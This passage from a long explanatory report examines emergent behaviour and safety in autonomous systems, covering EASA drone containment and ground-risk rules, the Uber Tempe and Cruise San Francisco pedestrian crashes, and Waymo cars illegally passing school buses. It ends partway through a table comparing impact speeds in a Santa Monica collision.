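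The planned route has a margin of airspace around it, where the crew try to bring a straying drone back. If the drone leaves that margin, the crew or an automatic device must end the flight immediately, so that the drone comes down within a buffer on the ground. The usual starting point is to make the buffer at least as wide as the drone's maximum height.

The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer and extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. EASA assumes that a runaway drone flies in a random direction, so the operator uses the average population density of the adjacent area instead of the highest. Denser surroundings or a large crowd within a kilometre can require stronger containment.

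At the low and medium levels of containment, the drone should leave its permitted airspace less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or the designer must show that no single probable failure would make it leave. At the high level, the limit is once in 10,000 hours. At the medium and high levels, no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer. EASA suggests achieving this with an independent termination system or a tether.

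Containment is an attractive answer to emergent behaviour because it works from the drone's position, not the reason the drone is there. A containment device can cut the motors at the boundary after a software fault, a strong gust or an interaction that nobody imagined. If the boundary always holds, engineers can protect the people outside it without listing every possible cause.

The causes of a loss of control still matter for people inside the boundary. SORA allows uninvolved people under the flight path and in the buffer, and their risk depends on how often the drone loses control. Only a controlled ground area, where the operator keeps uninvolved people out, removes this risk.

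The termination device can also fail for the same reason as the drone. If the drone leaves its airspace 0.001 times an hour and the device independently fails to stop it one time in 100, the drone flies away 0.00001 times an hour. With 1,000 people per square kilometre outside that airspace and the same impact area as before, that gives one death per million hours. But if one exit in ten results from a false position reading that also prevents the device from triggering, the death rate is about eleven times higher.

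EASA's ban on single failures would cover a broken position sensor that both systems rely on. It may not cover an interaction between working parts, because EASA defines a failure as an event after which a part no longer functions as intended, and states that errors "are not considered failures". An analysis limited to failures could have missed the cause of the Mars lander accident, because the leg sensors were behaving normally. EASA addresses part of this gap at medium and high containment by requiring designers to follow a recognised development standard for software whose errors could directly send the drone beyond the buffer.

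Containment therefore reduces the number of causes engineers have to consider, but they still have to find the ones that could let the drone cross the boundary. A tether leaves the fewest, because engineers mainly have to check that the line is the right length, that it and its attachment points are strong enough, and that the propellers cannot cut it.

### Crowds, fleets and maps

Population density changes during the day, so a single figure for a district can be badly wrong at lunchtime. The Seoul study instead estimated population by place and time in a commercial district and a residential one. SORA partly accounts for these changes by giving credit for flying at quieter times and for watching the ground. Operators must also check for large scheduled outdoor gatherings within a kilometre. These measures would not reliably predict a spontaneous street party, though an observer might notice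 one in time to stop the flight.

Failures across a fleet may have a common cause, such as a faulty software update. Suppose 100 of the invented drones fly over different parts of a city. If they fail independently, they cause 0.001 deaths an hour in total, usually one at a time. If they always fail together, the hourly average is the same, but once in 10,000 hours all 100 crash and kill about ten people. The target does not distinguish between these cases. For drones flying together, as in a light show, EASA recommends examining common-cause failures and adapting SORA in consultation with the authority. It leaves collisions between drones to a future revision.

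Population maps can understate or overstate the risk to people on the ground. EASA suggests maps with grid squares of 200 by 200 metres for flights up to about 150 metres high, and acknowledges that maps based on census data may show shopping or industrial areas as empty when they are full of people during the day. The consultancy Egis reports in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* that FlyingBasket, a drone operator, found that finer maps can exaggerate the risk.

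In an invented example, a square kilometre is empty except for one apartment block with 400 residents. On a one-kilometre grid, the density is 400 people per square kilometre, which puts the smallest drones in class 4. On a 200-metre grid, the square containing the block has a density of 10,000, which puts them in class 6. The finer map is more accurate for a drone hovering over the block, but if the drone only passes the block briefly, using the densest square for the whole flight overstates the risk. Operators can offer better evidence, such as satellite images or site visits. EASA has also worked with Eurostat and national authorities on guidelines for population density.

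The failure rates are also open to dispute. DCRO's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), an industry white paper, reports a consensus among manufacturers and operators that the assumed fly-away rates "are not based on real data and are unrealistic". Both groups have to pay for containment, so they have an interest in lower figures. EASA describes SORA's assumptions as credible and conservative, but checking the rates would require records of real flights.

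### Why this does not work on a pavement

A drone can usually do its job at some distance from uninvolved people, but a delivery robot has to travel along the pavement where they walk. A pavement two metres wide has no room for a 30-metre separation or an empty buffer, and nobody can brief every pedestrian and obtain their explicit consent. A virtual boundary could keep the robot out of the road, but it would not separate the robot from the pedestrians it might hit on the pavement.

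The ground-risk calculation does not transfer well to pavement robots either. A falling drone hits whoever is underneath, so multiplying density by area is a reasonable approximation. A pavement robot passes people all the time, and whether it hits someone depends on what it and the person do in the last few seconds. A child may run towards it, or an adult may step aside in the same direction as the robot.

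A pavement robot can often stop without falling on anybody, and its low weight and speed limit the harm it can do, much as a parachute does for a drone. Its designers have to rely mainly on these features and on sensing people nearby. The standards for ground robots, covered in a later section, take the same approach. Designers also have to consider how the robot might behave unexpectedly when somebody is right beside it.

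## Two pedestrian collisions outside the design: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. In October 2023, an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco just after another car had struck her. The robotaxi stopped with her underneath, then drove on and dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries. In both cases, the car's software dealt badly with a pedestrian in a situation its designers had not properly planned for.

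### Tempe: the last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, which did all the driving on mapped test routes. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, the car was on its second lap of an 11-mile loop, doing about 45 mph on a dry road with streetlights. Herzberg was crossing the road about 115 metres before the next pedestrian crossing.

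The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the 2018 Tempe crash from the car's recordings.

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For instance, it would normally assign a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

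| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
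| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second pause in braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The pause ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | The safety driver takes the wheel |

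The car slowed slightly near the end, mostly because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would continue across. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, and it could not determine from a single position that she was moving. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build a new track, it predicted that she would travel along a lane, because it had classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle.

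Each rule makes some sense on its own. Most vehicles follow their lane, and discarding an old track is reasonable if the sensors may have picked up a different object. The problem was combining these rules with a classifier that kept changing its output.

The software also gave no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could predict that they would cross the road only from their observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB attributes the software's failure to ever classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the same gap in the design. The design assumed that people cross only at crossings, which Adelard's template warns against, and Uber had good reason to know that this was false. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing elsewhere. Uber used motorised dummies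 to train its drivers to look out for them.

### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then applied three rules that Uber had written for emergencies, meaning situations that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit.

- It held back from braking for one second, while it checked that the danger was real or the safety driver took over. Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms.
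- After that second, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision.
- If the collision was unavoidable within the limits, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. It would not brake hard merely to soften the blow.

The software gave the safety driver no alert when the pause began, although the pause was partly there to give her time to act.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds shows how much the rules depended on one another. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. Removing the pause alone would have achieved little, because the software would have gone straight to the gentle slowdown. If Uber had also let the software brake to soften an impact, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, instead of 39, because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the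 crash, the impact speed would have fallen to a little over 20 mph. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reports that police calculated Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 cm) to get clear. That takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace, so even a small delay in the car's arrival might have prevented the collision.

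The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and Volvo had not designed the brakes to prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

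Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car's speed was at the top of the range Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking for. However, the British centre Thatcham Research re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. Uber had a technical reason for switching Volvo's system off, but it did not replace all of the system's functions. After the crash, Uber ran both systems together by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on which braking command should take priority.

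### The safety driver

The safety driver had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down there. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

An attentive driver could probably have prevented the Tempe crash. The NTSB estimates that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and the car could stop in 2.1 seconds under full braking. It therefore names the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

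The NTSB also describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. This tendency grows stronger as the machine becomes more reliable. She had completed this loop 73 times in automated mode. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person to run more cars. Supervisors could watch video of the drivers but rarely did, yet they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018.

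So Uber's braking rules relied on an attentive driver, but the driver behaved as if the software didn't need watching. She had at least three weeks of training and was an involved person under every definition in the earlier sections. Her case supports the US Department of Defense's advice not to rely on training alone to control hazards that can kill.

### What Herzberg could have known

Herzberg could have seen the car's headlights when its sensors first detected her, about 107 metres away, and the forward video shows her looking towards the car about a second before the impact. Arizona law required her to give way, and her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment. The NTSB lists her crossing as a contributing factor.

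The road layout was less clear. A brick path in the wide central reservation looked like a walkway, although four signs prohibited crossing. The two signs beside her half of the road faced the traffic, not the reservation. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and made the signs double-sided.

The NTSB could not tell whether she misjudged the car or expected it to brake for her. Expecting it to brake would have been risky, though human drivers often do brake for pedestrians. She could not have known that the software made no provision for people crossing there, that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, or that the person at the wheel was looking at a phone. A sober pedestrian would have been more likely to wait for the car to pass, but out of general caution around cars, since she could not have known any of this either.

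### What became of Uber's programme

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission a week later. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Testing resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. Uber had removed the pause in braking, allowed hard braking to soften a crash, and made the software keep an object's track when its class changed. The software could now also predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving group to Aurora, another developer.

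### San Francisco: the collision

The Cruise car had no safety driver. Remote assistance staff in Arizona could advise it, but nobody supervised it continuously. After the crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Philip Koopman, who studies automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) adds that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. Admissions that count against Cruise therefore deserve more weight than the reports' excuses for it.

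At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the Cruise car and a Nissan beside it set off from a traffic light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane first. In the 2.6 seconds this took, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived.

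That prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Cruise software had already predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It did not account for the possibility that two other road users might collide with each other, so the car did not slow down or prepare for what might follow. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver later fled.

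The Cruise software then tracked her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that braking as she entered the lane would have avoided the collision. The software sent its braking command about half a second later, and the car struck her at 18.6 mph.

Quinn Emanuel describes a car that braked hard but could not avoid the pedestrian. Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver could not have reacted in time either. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. He considers the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian inconsistent with California's rules of the road, but Exponent defends it by citing the software's superior ability to predict. Exponent then holds the car's late braking only to the standard of a human driver. Koopman's objection is persuasive, because a company that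 relies on fast electronic reactions to justify speeding up should be judged on those reactions when something goes wrong.

### Why pulling over caused harm

The car's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the movement, and one wheel began to spin. The software stopped the car in response to the wheel slip, but never recognised that a person was underneath. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

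Pulling over was the car's minimal-risk manoeuvre, which it performs when it cannot safely carry on. As Koopman points out, the remaining risk need not be the lowest available, despite the name, because the industry's definition only requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions. A car that stays in the lane may be hit again or hold up an ambulance. Cruise was also under pressure to keep its cars moving, because the city had repeatedly complained about robotaxis blocking streets and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design, though he has no direct evidence.

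All of this assumes that the space around and under the car is clear. Exponent found three errors that together led the car to move, according to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's location wrong. It therefore treated a frontal collision as a side impact.

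The woman's position explains much of this. The car's body partly blocked its laser sensors' view of the area close to the bumper and underneath the car. To work out what had happened, the software relied on tracking from just before the impact, which was already unreliable because the Nissan had thrown her sideways. A camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

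The manoeuvre therefore depended on the software correctly identifying the type of collision at a moment when it was especially likely to get this wrong. Wrongly moving after running somebody over can maim or kill them, which is far worse than blocking a lane for a while by wrongly staying still after a side impact. If one in every 1,000 apparent side impacts were really a person under the car (an invented figure), pulling over immediately each time would prevent 999 short blockages but drag one person.

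Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving after a collision. The staff in Arizona had video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Waiting would probably have helped, though these staff were not a reliable safeguard. They described the crash as minor, and there is no indication that they called the emergency services. A bystander made that call two minutes after the impact.

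The injured woman could have avoided the first collision by obeying the signal, but once the Nissan had hit her, she could do nothing about the Cruise car. In an ordinary crash, someone trapped under a car can usually count on the driver knowing that something has happened. Exponent concedes that an alert human "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Passers-by might also have expected a stationary car to stay where it was, and they had one-twentieth of a second to find out that it would not. Briefing people in advance, as the European drone rules require for involved persons, would not have helped her once she was under the car.

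### What became of Cruise

Cruise did not volunteer the dragging to everyone who needed to know. By the time it met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees, including the chief executive, knew about it. But Cruise omitted it from its first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, and showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country.

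In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, a car with this software might try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. NHTSA adds, citing Cruise's filing, that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, cites a news report that the company paid the woman more than $8 million. Cruise restarted supervised driving on 14 May 2024, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). That December, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's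 robotaxi work.

### Does calling a failure "emergent" excuse it?

An obvious objection to calling these crashes emergent is that it makes them sound like bad luck. If a collision "arose from interactions", perhaps nobody designed it and nobody is to blame. Cruise staff said similar things without using the word "emergent". Some said it was "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, or called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The chief executive kept the fleet running at first because he considered the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

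The first section defined emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from interactions, so it can be emergent even if a more diligent team might have foreseen it. The objection is therefore not decisive, as it would be if "emergent" meant "unforeseeable". For each fault, whether it arose from interactions is a separate question from whether it could have been foreseen.

| Fault | Did it arise from an interaction? | Could the company have foreseen it? |
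|---|---|---|
| Uber's software gave no goal to people away from crossings | No, it was an omission | Yes, its drivers met such people routinely |
| Changing classes wiped out Herzberg's track | Yes, with the goals attached to each class | Probably, by replaying recorded crossings through the software |
| Uber's software held back from braking | Partly; the rules were deliberate but relied on the driver | Yes |
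| Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking | No, it was a choice | Yes |
| The safety driver stopped watching | Yes, between a person and a fairly reliable machine | Yes, Uber had caught 18 drivers using phones |
| The Cruise car accelerated towards a woman in a crossing | No | Yes, traffic law already covers it |
| Cruise's software ignored a likely collision between two other road users | No, it was an omission | Yes, in general terms |
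| Cruise's software mistook a run-over for a side impact | Yes, between the Nissan, the woman's position, the sensors and the map | The exact sequence, no; a person under the car, yes |
| The Cruise car moved without waiting for help | Partly; the rule was deliberate but relied on a correct reading of the impact | Yes |

Engineers did not need to predict this exact collision to guard against the misread impact. This is the easiest failure to excuse, since it would be unreasonable to expect them to foresee that a Nissan would hit a woman who had already cleared the robotaxi's lane and throw her back into it. But people can end up under cars in many ways, such as falling from a bicycle or tripping at a kerb, and checking underneath before moving off covers all of them. Under the strict definition of a hazard that Dobbe takes from Leveson, a car that moves off after a collision without this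 check is already in a hazardous state, even if nobody is there.

A company that runs a fleet has a weak excuse for overlooking a type of crash because it is rare. Cruise estimated that the uncorrected software could have led to another crash of this kind about once in every 10 to 100 million miles (Insurance Journal, 2023). If each of the 950 recalled cars drove 20,000 miles a year (an invented figure), the fleet would cover 19 million miles a year and have a similar collision somewhere between about once every six months and once every five years. Cruise made this estimate after the crash and might have estimated a much lower risk beforehand. Even so, the company can plan as a normal matter for an event that an ordinary driver would never expect to see.

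Hindsight makes some of these judgements look easier than they were. Anyone who knows how Herzberg died can see that discarding an object's tracking history is dangerous, but an engineer in 2017 was probably weighing hundreds of such rules. This partly excuses the engineer. It excuses Uber less, because safety procedures exist partly to catch dangerous combinations that individuals cannot be expected to notice. Uber had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Macrae adds that staff who identified a safety concern could not halt testing, and that new software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of tests on a test track.

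Refusing to call anything emergent also encourages investigators to look for a single broken part or a single guilty person. Both crashes involved a driver who was convenient to blame. Uber could have blamed its distracted safety driver, and Quinn Emanuel did stress that the San Francisco crash would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, so a search limited to broken parts would have found nothing to repair. Cruise named one component in its recall, the collision detection subsystem. Correcting only that component might keep a car stationary after the next impact, but the car would still accelerate towards people in crossings and fail to respond to collisions about to happen in the next lane.

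## Waymo cars near schools, 2025 and 2026

After the Cruise crash, Koopman recommended that a robotaxi wait for advice from a person before it moves off again. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, asked a person for advice and waited for the reply. The reply was wrong, and the car drove past the bus. No crash followed. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already issued a recall to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, which they had been doing in Austin and Atlanta for months.

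American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Texas law requires drivers who approach a stopped bus showing these signals to stop and stay stopped. The signals protect children getting on or off, who may have to cross the road.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary order of events based on video. At about 7:55 a.m., the bus was heading west on a road with two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

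1. The Waymo, empty and heading east, stopped for the bus. No other vehicle had yet done so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the other westbound lane.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same.

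Six vehicles passed the bus, and only the Waymo sent a query first. According to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, the passing cars prompted the query. The NTSB gives only the order of events, but that explanation is plausible because traffic moving past a bus is some evidence that it doesn't have to stop for the bus.

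The car had behaved cautiously up to that point, and without an answer it would probably have stayed where it was for a while. The violation required both the assistant's mistaken "No" and software that treated that one answer as permission to pass the bus, overriding the car's correct decision to stop.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant said "No". The wording of the question may have contributed, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. The assistant may also have had a poor view or been misled by the cars going by. Four drivers at the scene had already made the same mistake or ignored the law, so the error was not unusual.

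A hypothetical example shows how assistants who are usually right can still make a fleet less safe. Suppose the fleet's cars meet 1,000 stopped school buses with their signals on. The cars recognise 950 of them and wait. In the other 50 cases the software has low confidence, so the cars stop and request help from assistants, who answer correctly 98% of the time. The one wrong answer sends a car past a bus, which would not have happened if the cars had waited for the bus to leave in all 50 cases.

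The assistants are useful in the opposite case, when a bus has parked with its lights off and a car might block a lane for an hour without requesting their help. But, as with the Cruise car, moving when it should wait is a far worse mistake than waiting unnecessarily.

Waymo could therefore require more than a single "No" before a car passes a bus. The car could wait until its own cameras confirmed that the stop arm had folded in, or it could ask a second assistant. If each assistant independently erred 2% of the time, both would be wrong in one of every 2,500 doubtful cases, but they would both be wrong more often if the same poor video misled them.

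In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, NHTSA first asked about the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, including the criteria the car or the assistant uses to decide that the car may proceed. Waymo had until 20 January to reply, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), so the Austin incident happened between the request and the deadline. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how autonomous-vehicle companies use remote assistants. Remote assistants can also respond too slowly when many cars request help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut covered in the next section.

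### The software fault behind the recall

Waymo's recall in December 2025 dealt with a different fault, which involved no human helper. Its cars had a feature that stopped them from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and make it drive on to clear the path.

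This behaviour is emergent because it came from the interaction of two sensible design choices, a feature that keeps the car out of a bus's way and improved prediction software. The feature had been in the cars before without causing this behaviour, so engineers who tested the new software on its own might have seen nothing wrong. They would have needed to test the two together at a stopped school bus.

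The earliest case Waymo has identified was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October, engineers investigating why Waymo's cars were passing school buses more often found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on.

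A television report from Atlanta had prompted federal investigators to get involved. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached a bus from a side street on 22 September and at first stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

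On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file one, and the company did so on 10 December. By then every affected car had the new software.

### What the counts show

On 20 November, the Austin school district's lawyers wrote that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the school year began. In one case, a student had just walked in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's public schools counted six incidents between May and 11 November.

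The recalled fault cannot explain all of these incidents. Atlanta's count goes back to May, three months before Waymo released the faulty combination. Waymo has linked only 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Some of the gap may exist because not every incident leads to a citation. But Waymo cars evidently passed school buses for more than one reason, and correctly fixing one cause would leave the others.

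The Austin district argued that the fix was failing, because five of the 19 violations it cited came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, which weakens this evidence, because some of those cars may not have had it yet.

Later incidents are harder to explain away. Waymo received its 20th Austin citation of the school year on 1 December, two weeks after it finished installing the fix, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Education Week (2026) reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January. The NTSB lists an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route. It also looked into an incident on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally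 passing an Austin school bus*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate and can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall. In its filing, NHTSA cited "a large number of reported incidents" and said "a majority" occurred after 17 November 2025, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency has kept the total confidential and has not found that the remedy failed.

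The public counts seem to differ from NHTSA's. The Austin and Atlanta school districts had together recorded 25 incidents by 20 November 2025, and far fewer later incidents have become public. Either NHTSA has reports that the two districts never publicised, or it counts incidents differently.

The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it (invented figures). Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.8. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can make this comparison without the real total and the number of school buses the cars encountered. A lower rate would also not show whether Waymo had fixed the fault behind the recall, since the remaining incidents could come from that fault, from wrong answers by remote assistants or from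 something else.

Waymo said in response to the query that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo would also welcome further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*.

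### Whether to keep driving during school hours

The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. A district spokesperson told Community Impact that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused".

Waymo stated in its recall report that no collisions resulted from the fault, and that the sensors and software that detect pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. Its chief safety officer said that the November update had made its cars "better than human drivers" around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). He also cited the fleet's low rate of injuries to pedestrians, a kind of evidence that a later section examines.

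Twenty-five illegal passes without a collision are too few to show that the risk of hitting a child was low. If each pass had a 10% chance of hitting a child, there would still be about a 7% chance of no collisions in 25 passes. The true risk was probably much lower than 10%, because in most cases no child would have been in the car's path, and the car might have braked for one who was.

Given the five other vehicles in Austin, the comparison with human drivers seems to have some merit, but it is an odd standard for this rule because drivers who break it are also breaking the law. Waymo can also control its fleet in ways that no city can control its human drivers. It can change the behaviour of the whole fleet within a couple of weeks, as it did in November, or decide at headquarters to keep every car away from school buses. However, one faulty release can also spread a new way of breaking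 the law across the fleet.

Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what criteria a company should use for suspending service when its software is proven to be breaking road rules. Stopping for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, would have been expensive. Waymo could have taken cheaper measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars, which Koopman mentions, or trying to route the cars away from streets where buses were picking up students. Under the British ALARP test, it would have had to justify rejecting each of these measures. American regulators do not apply that test, and Waymo kept its service running.

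### Santa Monica: a child runs out

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked for her, and the dispute is about how fast it should have been going before she appeared. Neither a bus signal nor a remote assistant contributed to the collision.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the Waymo. At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but its right headlight area struck her. She fell, then walked to the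 kerb with minor injuries.

The car stopped almost immediately after the impact. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. This was a much better response than Cruise's in San Francisco, where a bystander had to call the emergency services.

According to Waymo, the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The human figure has to come from a model, since nobody can repeat the event with a person at the wheel. A rough calculation suggests the figure is plausible. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car would need to react only about a quarter of a second sooner than the human to account for the gap between 6 and 14 mph.

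But Waymo's comparison assumes that the hypothetical human driver is travelling at 17 mph too. The table varies the approach speed, assuming that the driver takes one second to react and that the girl always appears just under nine metres away. It does not account for how far she would have moved in the meantime.

| Speed before braking | Waymo car hits her at | Attentive human hits her at |
|---|---|---|
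| 25 mph | About 24 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
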